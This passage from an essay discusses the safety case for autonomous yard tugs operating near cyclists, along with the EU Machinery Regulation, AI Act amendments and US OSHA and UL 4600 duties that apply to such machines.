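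Supporters of deployment can also point out that human-driven vehicles already injure people in yards. If good evidence indicated that the tugs would cause fewer injuries, refusing to use them would also do harm. But the comparison has to cover the same yard and the same people, because a fall in total injuries would not help cyclists whose own risk had doubled.

These replies justify a cautious trial in some yards, but they do not remove the objection. The people exposed should at least know about the trial, have a say in its conditions and be able to report problems without blame. The operator should also be ready to end the trial. The tug is not ready to work near people if its safety case depends on injuries to reveal serious faults.

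### The law in Europe

As of December 2026, a tug entering the EU market must still meet the Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, replaces it on 20 January 2027.

*Safety and Highly Automated Machinery* (de Koning, 2025) summarises the new law's requirements for autonomous mobile machinery, drawing on doctoral research in Finland. Each machine must have a supervisory function and be unable to operate while that function is inactive. HMS Networks, which makes industrial communication equipment, locates this requirement in section 3.2.4 of Annex III. The supervisor must be able to receive information from the machine remotely. The control system must be able to carry out its safety functions independently, even when the supervisor has ordered an action.

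The tug's own safety functions must detect the cyclist at the crossing and stop the tug without relying on the supervisor. A supervisor responsible for several tugs cannot be expected to notice the rider, understand the danger and stop the right tug in two seconds, but can deal with an open gate or a machine that has halted.

De Koning warns that the new law has not made compliance easier, because it is unclear which standards a highly automated machine should follow. Wolny and colleagues explain that certain safety components need a third-party assessment if they continue learning in use. Even a cyclist detector whose training ended before sale may need one if no harmonised standard covers it. Manufacturers who follow a harmonised standard are legally presumed to comply.

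In an article for KAN, the German occupational-safety commission, Blaise considers it virtually impossible at present for technical measures to cover all the relevant conditions, and wants organisational measures to deal with the remaining risk. Blaise writes that until a technical solution makes autonomous machines completely safe, it remains to be determined whether compliance with the Machinery Regulation can be guaranteed at all. In a yard that cyclists visit, gate procedures are one such organisational measure, which is a reason to test them as thoroughly as the machines' brakes.

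In July 2026 the European Union moved machinery to a different part of its AI Act to avoid overlap with machinery law. Only a few of the Act's provisions now apply directly to high-risk AI systems in machinery. Wolny and colleagues describe the earlier arrangement, under which an AI safety component that needed third-party assessment would also have had to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

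Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, which are the parts of the law closest to revising a safety case. Until standards under the Machinery Regulation cover high-risk AI, manufacturers may rely on suitable standards adopted under the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that the Machinery Regulation's general health and safety requirements apply in the meantime.

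KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the change as a late amendment that long remained contentious. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that it leaves AI-specific protections uncertain for two years and that standards cannot replace legal guarantees. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to brake for a worker and keeps no record that could explain the failure.

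The concern about records is justified, since investigators need records to correct the fault. But the same reform that moved the rules into machinery law also postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements for AI in other regulated products to August 2028, so the move is not the only cause of the delay. How well the new rules protect workers will depend on what the Commission writes.

### The position in the United States

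The United States has no general law like the Machinery Regulation to make manufacturers assess industrial machines before sale. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 places the main duty on employers, who must keep their workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm to employees.

An employer might argue that an unforeseen hazard was not a recognised one. That would be hard to argue about cyclists if the yard has a bicycle rack, and even harder if someone has already reported a near miss. The duty also covers employees, so an injured visitor may have to rely on other law.

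UL 4600 is voluntary unless a contract or regulation requires it, and Outrider planned to begin driverless work with selected customers in the second half of 2025. An American yard operator who wants a safety case, access to field data or notice of software changes should therefore require them in the purchase contract.
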